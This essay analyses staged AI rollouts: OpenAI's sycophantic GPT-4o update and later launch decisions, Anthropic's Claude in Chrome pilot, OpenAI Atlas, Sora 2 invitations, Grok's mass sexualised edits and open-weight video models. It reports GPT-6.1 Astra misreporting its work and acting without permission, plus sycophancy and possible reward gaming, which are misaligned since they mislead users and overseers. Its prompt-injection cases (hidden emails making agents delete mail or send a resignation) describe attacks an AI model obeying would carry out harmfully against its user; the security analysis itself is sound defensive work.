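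OpenAI had received signs of a slower-developing problem before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives got puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. The MIT study, which OpenAI published the same month, had given the company's safety researchers the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months.

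The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days, so the cases can't be used to measure the harm from the April update. But they suggest that the rollback left the more serious problem in place. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, more than four months after those first emails. It had adjusted the system prompt of the remaining version, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such instructions affect a model's replies less than further training. OpenAI dealt with the conspicuous flattery in days, but the speed of that rollback is little indication of how quickly it could deal with the slower harm, which took months.

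### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two posts OpenAI promised several changes to how it launches models:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would include tests for sycophancy in the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
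- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would "in some cases" add an opt-in alpha phase, in which interested users try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept the promise about testing within months. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored replies to a fixed set of messages for sycophancy (lower is better). GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. More importantly, OpenAI changed its A/B tests to measure sycophancy in a random sample of replies. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This kind of test doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the reply, so it could have stopped HH.

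One part of the old problem may remain, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the same grading method produced both the reward and the test results, the model could have learned to score well without becoming equally honest with users. Outside evidence does point to a real improvement. In October 2025, a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) still found sycophancy in 12% of cases for OpenAI's GPT models, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini, 35% for Alibaba's Qwen and 40% for Mistral's models.

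The promise to block launches is harder to assess. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and for how its models respond to signs of mental illness. A month later it released two versions of GPT-5.1. Both did slightly worse than their predecessors on the fixed test for emotional reliance. In the A/B test, the reasoning version had clearly improved, while the quicker, more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to have got worse, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the error bars were wide because bad replies of this kind are very rare and the A/B tests were fairly small. OpenAI launched both versions and said it would keep investigating.

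This doesn't clearly break the promise. OpenAI never said that every decline would block a launch, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could have run a larger test to settle the question before the launch instead of relying on measurements afterward. It also hasn't published how large a decline would have stopped the release. Willison complained that the addendum gives almost no detail about what OpenAI's internal tests contain, so outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was.

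OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure at the time. Some users had found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. No public evidence connects the memo to the decision on GPT-5.1, but OpenAI was again weighing a measure of popularity against weak signs of harm.

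Two later decisions were more cautious. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that employees and investors had worried about minors and unhealthy emotional dependence, and that OpenAI wanted long-term research on the effects first. The company was willing to wait even though it had little hard data on the harm.

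The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor. But it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception in April 2025, but in September 2026 it cancelled a flagship release partly because of it. The company had also moved some checks earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, released at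 the start of September, that could block even internal use.

GPT-6.1 Astra was probably an easier case than HH. An agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions annoys the customers who rely on it, so making it safer also makes it more popular. With HH, OpenAI would have had to withhold a version that its users preferred because a few employees had a bad feeling about it. No such decision has become public since, and outsiders can't easily tell whether hands-on testers now have more influence.

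OpenAI has become more open about its updates. It published safety results for the October 2025 version of GPT-5 and for GPT-5.1, including the unfavourable ones. In September 2026 it disclosed six new incidents of misbehaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

OpenAI has shown the least progress on its promise of an opt-in alpha phase, and doesn't appear to have described one publicly since. Volunteers aren't typical users, as Microsoft found with Windows, and enthusiasts might have liked HH as much as other users did. But volunteers know they are testing something new and can explain what bothers them. In the A/B test of HH, a user who found the praise excessive could do little more than press thumbs-down.

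## The Claude for Chrome pilot

An AI agent that acts in a web browser can do harm in seconds, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update did its harm over days. In August 2025 Anthropic released such an agent, Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome), to 1,000 users, and made it generally available a year later. During that year it published how often attacks on the agent succeeded, so outsiders can compare the risk with the number of people exposed.

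### Harm that is complete before anyone responds

A browser agent reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms, often using accounts its user is logged in to. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that the model receives its instructions and the outside material as a single text, with no reliable boundary between them. It can therefore treat an attacker's sentence as an order from its user.

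Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes one of the company's tests, which used an email that seemed to come from the user's employer. The email told staff to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and said they didn't need to confirm. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Attackers can hide such instructions from the user in white text on a white background or in an invisible form field.

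In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used seven browser agents, including Anthropic's, to book flights, shop and post on a forum. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes. A harmful payment or deletion during such a task takes seconds, so the developer couldn't receive a complaint in time to protect that victim, and a rollback wouldn't recover the money or the stolen data.

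The developer has more time to stop a campaign against many people. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose 1% of all users' agents read such a page every hour, one in ten of those agents follows the text's instructions, and the developer needs five hours to notice and block the page. With 1,000 users, about 50 agents read the page and five follow the instructions. With a million users, 5,000 follow them. Blocking the page within half an hour would reduce that to 500.

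A small first stage limits how many people are harmed, but it doesn't protect the users who are in it. Protecting them requires safeguards that work before the agent acts. Developers can train the model to ignore malicious instructions, have a second program check each action, or have the agent ask the user to confirm it.

### Defences at the start of the pilot

The first 1,000 users were subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It had already tested the agent with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when Claude had no special defences and 11.2% of the time when it had them. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

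Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content. It also improved Claude's standing instructions and began testing classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions or unusual requests for data.

Anthropic ran its tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for permission less often. Attacks may therefore have succeeded less than 11.2% of the time against users who approved each step, provided they read what they were approving. Blocking financial sites also prevented some of the most harmful actions, however often attacks succeeded. But the agent could still read email, and an attacker can email anyone.

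A success rate of one in nine is high for a product that customers use. Two days before the launch, Simon Willison had written that agentic browser extensions were probably "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. On launch day, Willison (2025) repeated that view in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* but credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Anthropic justified going ahead by saying that other companies' browser agents were already appearing and that internal tests couldn't reproduce how people really browse.

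### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) give the dates of the first five steps. Anthropic dates the general release to 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began.

| Date | Who had access | Attack success with defences, as published at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | No new figure |
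| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | No new figure |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, still as a beta | No new figure |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, general availability | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The three sets of figures come from three different tests. For the November figures, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. It also ran this attacker against the original defences to measure the effect of the new ones. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 10.7% of attacks succeeded with the launch defences and 2.0% with the new defences. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the rate slightly further, to 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model. Anthropic added that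 even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

A persistent attacker could succeed much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, that wasn't specific to browsers. A single very strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. An attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

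By the general release, no attack in Anthropic's earlier test succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced the test with one that used stronger attacks devised by professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 3.8% of these attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without the extra safeguards, and none succeeded with the safeguards on. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded with the safeguards on. Anthropic reviewed these cases by hand and found that all were of low severity.

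Anthropic also ran the new test on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025. The model failed 16.7% of the time, up from the 1.4% published that November. Some of the settings and the grading differed, but the main change was that the attackers had improved. The failure rate depends on the attackers as much as on the agent, so a low rate against last year's attacks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle next year's attacks.

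According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios, and that estimate may not apply to new kinds of attack. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of irreversible harms, such as data theft and unintended payments. That benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, and Anthropic ran it without its additional safeguards.

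As the attack rate fell, Anthropic also gave the agent more freedom. From November, users could schedule tasks to run automatically, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. Since the general release, Claude has been able to act without approval for each step, while a classifier checks every action first. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude now asks permission to open financial sites, which the pilot had blocked. A successful attack may therefore do more damage than in 2025, though it is much less likely.

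### A safety threshold or a product calendar

When the pilot began, Anthropic said it wanted to get attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available. It didn't say what rate would be low enough, so it could defend almost any later expansion as consistent with that aim.

The November expansion is the best evidence that safety results influenced the rollout. Anthropic said its improvements had informed the decision, and the new defences had cut the attack rate to about a fifth of its previous level. The general release also followed a large, measured improvement, and came eight months after all paying customers had gained access to the beta. A company timing releases only to suit sales would have had little reason to keep the beta label that long, though keeping a label is a smaller sacrifice than restricting access.

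The September expansions don't fit this explanation well. In Anthropic's November comparison, 10.8% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, the default model from 29 September, with the original defences, almost the same rate as for Sonnet 4. Unless Anthropic had already introduced some of the new defences, it gave the agent to at least ten times as many people at about the original level of risk.

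Anthropic could have set a threshold that kept the number of potential victims constant as the pilot grew. If an average attack from the November test had reached all of the first 1,000 users, about 107 would have been victims. To keep that number the same with 10,000 users, Anthropic would have needed an attack success rate of about 1.1%. At the 1.4% it reached in November, the limit would have been about 7,600 users. Anthropic had already admitted more users than that by mid-September, when the rate was probably still above 10%. But it never promised to follow such a rule, and it may have accepted more risk as it learned how people used the agent.

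Every expansion also coincided with new features or models. Anthropic added longer workflows on 16 September and switched to Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. The November expansion brought Opus 4.5, and the December one added a connection to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Software companies normally bundle changes this way, and a better model can itself be a reason to expand. In December, though, Anthropic cited "months of real-world testing" without publishing any results.

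Anthropic seems more likely to have relied on a general judgement about safety than on a fixed threshold. Security results probably influenced the November and August 2026 decisions, while the September and December ones look more like parts of a product schedule. Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported postponing an expansion because an attack rate was too high, which would be stronger evidence.

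### How many attacks the first users would have met

Anthropic hoped the pilot would reveal real attacks that its own tests had missed. Whether 1,000 users could find them depends on how common such attacks were. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a crawl made in October 2025, during the pilot, and found prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

Most of these had aims other than theft. Many told AI systems to return random numbers, to spoil the data that automated collectors gathered, and others tried to protect content from copying or to promote a product. After adding two sources that searched specifically for injections, Khodayari and colleagues found only 141 pages with destructive commands and 10 that tried to extract secrets. Even if all 151 had come from the crawl, they would make up about one in eight million of its pages.

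If each of the 1,000 users had Claude read 20 pages a day, they would have covered 420,000 pages in the 21 days before the first expansion. The second row of the table assumes a constant 10,000 users from 16 September. That number is a minimum because Anthropic later gave access to the rest of the waiting list.

| Period | Pages read | Expected injections of any kind | Expected destructive commands or attempts to extract secrets |
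|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August to 16 September, 1,000 users | 420,000 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| 26 August to 24 November, growing to 10,000 users | 14.2 million | 115 | 1.8 |

The first group of 1,000 users had about a 5% chance of encountering a dangerous page. Attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack on the group was about one in 170. Anthropic would have had to keep the group at that size for 13 months to expect one encounter.

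These estimates are probably too low. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they will have missed unusual attacks, and the crawl doesn't include private email. But Anthropic advised users to start with sites they trusted, and attackers had little reason to prepare attacks for 1,000 people. Even if dangerous injections were a hundred times as common as estimated, the first group would have encountered only about five in three weeks.

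Those five would also have been poor tests of the defences. Google scanned the same kind of web archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and crude experiments by website owners. It didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, although malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This scan was incomplete too, because it left out most social media.

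Deliberate testing produced far more evidence. Before the first customer had access, attacks succeeded in about 29 of Anthropic's 123 test cases, a rate of 23.6%. In November, Anthropic made at least 2,200 attempts against each combination of model and defences. Against Sonnet 4 with only the original defences, 10.7% of attempts succeeded, or at least 235.

The pilot was better suited to showing how the agent behaved when nobody was attacking it. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000 would raise about 420 false alarms in the first three weeks, enough to study. Anthropic also wanted to learn which permissions people needed. This information helps security indirectly, because users who get too many warnings may stop reading them.

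Anthropic has published little about what it learned from the pilot. It later said that its library of attacks came from real-world monitoring, its automated attackers and outside testers, but not how many came from each. The pilot probably improved safety most clearly by keeping the number of users down while Anthropic built better defences through testing. This helped most in the first three weeks, before the tenfold expansion.

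### OpenAI's broader launch of Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT, on 21 October 2025. It was available worldwide on Macs, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got agent mode immediately (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). OpenAI called agent mode a preview but didn't limit it to a fixed number of people.

OpenAI relied instead on restricting what the agent could do. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it without access to their logged-in accounts. OpenAI already had some experience, having spent thousands of hours testing for attacks and released an earlier version, ChatGPT agent, the same year. It still warned that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack.

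Several social media users demonstrated successful attacks almost at once, Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October. One attack hid commands in buttons that copied text to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked them. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded by pointing to existing safeguards and to systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns.

Two months after the launch, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a larger change. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. This attacker proposes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and improves the injection. In one example, it planted an email telling the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the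 chief executive instead.

The automated attacker found a new class of attacks. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It didn't mention pausing the rollout or limiting who could use agent mode. It gave no attack rate before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became or compare it with Claude in Chrome at that time. OpenAI said prompt injection, like online scams, would probably never be "fully 'solved'".

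Both companies relied mainly on deliberate testing to improve their defences, and OpenAI didn't need a small pilot for that. But if a capable attacker had appeared before the defences improved, a pilot would have confined the damage to its participants. OpenAI's system found some attacks that had appeared neither in its human testing nor in outside reports, and all subscribers who used agent mode were potentially exposed to them until the update.

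## Sora 2 by invitation and Grok image editing without one

A browser agent mainly endangers its user, while a tool for making fake images endangers the person pictured, who may never have used the tool. Limiting the number of users protects that person only indirectly, because one user can make hundreds of fakes and post them where millions will see them. OpenAI admitted people to its video app Sora by invitation in September 2025. Three months later Elon Musk's company xAI let anyone on the social network X edit photographs with its chatbot, Grok.

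### Who could get into Sora

Sora 2 is a model that makes short videos with sound from a written description. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 in an iPhone app for the United States and Canada, a week after giving the app to its own staff. In the app, which worked like a social network, users could record their face and voice as a "cameo" to put themselves in videos, and could let friends or everyone use it.

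On the same day, OpenAI gave two different reasons for the invitations. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists them among the safety measures. The launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), says they were meant "to make sure you come in with your friends". These aims conflict because a company looking for faults wants invitations to spread more slowly than a company trying to fill a social network does.

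Heavy users of the first Sora and subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan had priority for invitations to Sora 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Each person admitted then got four invite codes to share, GameRevolution reported.

Sora's head, Bill Peebles, said the app passed a million downloads in less than five days, according to BetaNews' *Text-to-video app Sora surges past 1 million downloads*. Influencer Marketing Hub's *OpenAI’s Sora Surpasses 1 Million Downloads in Record Time* reports a lower estimate from the analytics firm Appfigures, 627,000 iPhone installations in the first week. Neither figure is a count of users, because anyone could download the app and wait for a code.

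People could also get around the queue. Some reportedly resold codes for $10 to $45, which OpenAI had forbidden, according to Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand*. Within days, Invideo, a video service from another company, offered Sora 2 to customers anywhere with no waiting list. On 6 October OpenAI opened the model to software developers (TechInformed, 2026). The invitations therefore limited access to the app much more than to the model.

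### How an invitation chain outgrows its moderators

In a percentage ramp, the developer decides how large the next stage will be. In an invitation chain, the users decide. If the first N₀ users each pass on r codes that somebody uses, and the newcomers do the same, the number of users after n rounds is

N₀ × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ)

The chain dies out if r is below 1, and each round is larger than the last if r is above 1. The table shows the result after five rounds for a hypothetical app that starts with 1,000 people. In this example, one user in 100 reports a video each day, and a moderator can review 200 reports a day.

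| Codes used per person | Users after five rounds | Reports per day | Moderators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630 | 4 |
| 3 | 364,000 | 3,640 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,365,000 | 13,650 | 69 |

With a popular app, a round may take only a day. If people use all four codes, the company needs 69 moderators by the end of the week instead of one, and it can't hire and train people that fast. OpenAI hasn't published how many people it started with or how many codes they used, so the table can't be checked against Sora's real growth, which also included people OpenAI admitted directly.

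Automatic filters handle growth better, but they miss a share of bad videos. In OpenAI's tests with hostile prompts, Sora's filters caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness. At that rate, if one user in 100 tried to make such a video each day, one or two videos a day would get past the filters with 10,000 users, and 160 would with a million.

A company can control the chain of invitations by issuing fewer codes, or by withholding new ones until it has reviewed what the previous round of users did. Invitations also leave a record of who admitted whom, which could help to trace a group of abusers unless they bought their codes from strangers.

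### What OpenAI changed after the launch

At launch, Sora was supposed to block videos of public figures and of any real person who hadn't consented through a cameo, and users couldn't upload videos or realistic photographs of people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users found ways around the limits within hours. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes early videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform.

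| Date in 2025 | Days since launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | 3 | Sam Altman promises owners of characters more control, including the option to block them |
| 8 October | 8 | Users complain that the app now blocks far more requests |
| 29 October | 29 | OpenAI drops the invitation requirement in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea |
| 11 November at the latest | 42 | OpenAI has restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other public figures |

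Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025) gives the date of Altman's promise. Character owners had leverage because, according to Cartoon Brew, talent agencies and studios were already telling clients to opt out and lawyers were predicting lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported on 11 November that in the cases of King, Michael Jackson and the television presenter Mister Rogers, OpenAI acted only after an outcry from their estates and an actors' union.

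People without famous names or lawyers had less protection. The owner of a cameo could see and delete any video made with it, including unpublished drafts. Someone who had never joined Sora had no cameo, so they couldn't see who was making videos of them and depended on the filters or on a friend noticing.

OpenAI responded to early signals by changing what the app would make, but it doesn't appear to have slowed admissions. It dropped the invitation requirement after four weeks, initially "for a limited time", according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). In November, the consumer group Public Citizen called for OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2.

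OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, but for other reasons. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited the company's focus and the growing demand for computing power. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes some of the lost interest to the new restrictions. OpenAI was still loosening its rules the day before it announced the closure, when it published *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), which lets users upload photographs of family and friends if they state that they have consent. OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return.

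### Nine days of Grok

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter other people's photographs. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) explains that a recently launched editing feature did this on commands as short as "remove her clothes". Grok posted the results in public. Users didn't need an invitation or a separate app.

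*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, the day Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. In 101 of the sexualised images the person was probably a child, which scales up to about 23,000.

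With a sample that large, chance could shift the three million by only about 1%, and the figure for children by about 20%. The definition of what to count matters more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it didn't say how many people had agreed to the picture. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and reached a deliberately cautious estimate of 1.8 million, which is still 200,000 images a day.

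CCDH's estimate works out at 273,000 sexualised images a day, or 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok took less than four hours to make 43,000, the number of videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held at its peak in 2023. Most of Grok's sexualised images came after Musk's post, so each day of delay after it added more than the average. If the sexualised share of Grok's output stayed at 65%, each day from 31 December to 8 January added about 318,000 sexualised images, including about 2,500 of children.

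X could hardly have missed this. On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it was monitoring, according to Indicator. On 5 January AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement and didn't mention the images. The harm coincided with popularity, as it had with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

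X first restricted the feature on 8 January. If it had acted on the day AI Forensics published its findings, it could have prevented up to 950,000 sexualised images. Acting on 1 January could have prevented about 2.2 million, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

xAI could have limited the total volume of images without judging what they showed. Grok had been posting about 35,000 images a day. If xAI had capped the whole service at 100,000 a day until staff had looked at a sample, Grok could have posted at most 900,000 images in those nine days instead of 4.4 million. A per-user limit would have worked less well, because much of the surge probably came from new people trying the feature.

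Stopping new images also didn't remove those already online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the sample was typical, nearly 7,000 such images were still accessible. Some remained available by direct link even after X had removed the post.

### Payment as an emergency brake

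On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the network to users who paid for certain premium features. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images, though they don't say by how much.

A payment requirement can help in an emergency because a company can impose it within hours, before it has trained a filter to recognise abusive requests. It excludes most casual users, and payment records make the remaining users easier to identify.

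But someone's ability to pay doesn't show what they intend to do. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make abusive images, but those who still could were as dangerous as before, and their images were no less harmful to the women pictured. If one user in 20 had a subscription, and subscribers used the feature as much as everybody else, abuse would fall by 95%, but Grok would still make about 16,000 sexualised images a day, or 111,000 in the week before X imposed a stricter rule.

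xAI had a better brake available. It could have switched off the editing of photographs of people for everyone until it had working safeguards. This would have cost users some harmless edits, but OpenAI had launched Sora with a similar restriction on uploads.

The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised in the announcement to stop users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

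On 22 January, after the changes on X, Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse material, had linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Outsiders could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but they have no such way to count those made in the app. Part of the fall on X may therefore have come from people moving to the app and website, where nobody outside xAI could see what they made.

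Governments responded within days. TechSpot (2026) listed France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil among the countries investigating. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP, and The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* names Indonesia and Malaysia as the first to act. X introduced its stricter rule after these investigations had begun, so regulators may have achieved more than researchers' early warnings did, although X didn't say what prompted the change.

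Sora's invitations explain at most part of the difference between the two launches. Sora also blocked pictures of people who hadn't consented, though imperfectly, while xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok the previous August. Sora's rules about real people probably did more to protect outsiders than its invitations did, because its audience grew so fast. Nobody has published a count of harmful Sora videos to compare with CCDH's figure.

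### Video models that anyone can download

People can also make fake videos with models whose weights are public. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, examined ten families of such models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month. They searched the developers' technical reports for precautions against fake sexual imagery made without consent.

None of the ten reports mentioned staged deployment or training the finished model to resist such use. Only the report for Alibaba's Wan mentioned filtering sexual material out of the training data, in a single sentence. Five developers prohibited such images in their licences, but they can't enforce a licence on a stranger's computer. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them. Kamachee and colleagues read only English documents, and when they wrote to all ten developers, only the makers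 of CogVideoX answered, saying briefly that they had filtered data and tested for sexual content.

Developers can still stage access to these models before they publish the weights. Kamachee and colleagues suggest beta tests and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without downloading it. The fine-tuning service is especially useful because much of the abuse comes from versions that users have modified. A preview that only accepts prompts wouldn't show how easily people could modify the model.

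A trial stage helps only if somebody tests for the harms the model could cause. Stability AI beta-tested the image model Stable Diffusion 1 before releasing it in August 2022, but reportedly didn't test whether it could make fake sexual images of real people. The model became a leading tool for making them.

Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data of version 2, which it released three months later. On Civitai, a site where people share modified models, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 variants of version 1 tagged as sexual and only 186 of version 2. The filter may not explain the whole difference, since the versions also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests how much a developer can still change before publishing a model. Users complained that version 2 was too restricted, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual material for its next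 major model, SDXL, which had 19,015 variants tagged as sexual.

Version 1 also remained available, so anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using the old one. The same is now true of video models. In the searches by Kamachee and colleagues, Wan accounted for 62% of the results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of its models, compared with 41% of the results for other video models. Later developers who stage their releases can't withdraw Wan, but they can avoid giving its users a better model.

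Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. The Grok case supports this view. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but abuse on X multiplied when such a tool became free, instant and built into a network people already used.

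## Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access for defenders

xAI restricted Grok's image editing only after the damage. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to defenders from the day it announced the model, 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security holes, and the holes that worried Anthropic were in other people's software.

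### A head start for repairs

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

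In the weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

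Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and feared that the capability would spread to people not committed to using it safely, who could then search for the same flaws. The purpose of Project Glasswing was to get those flaws repaired first.

This hold was meant to give partners time to repair important code, not to reveal faults in the model as a canary release does. The partners therefore didn't need to resemble later users, as long as they could make those repairs. A rollback would also have achieved little, because withdrawing the model doesn't fix a vulnerability that another developer's model can find.

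A defender-first window also takes longer to produce a benefit than a canary release, which has served its purpose once the developer notices the fault. The window makes users safer only if someone finds a security hole, confirms that it's real, writes a patch and gets users to install it before attackers have a comparable model.

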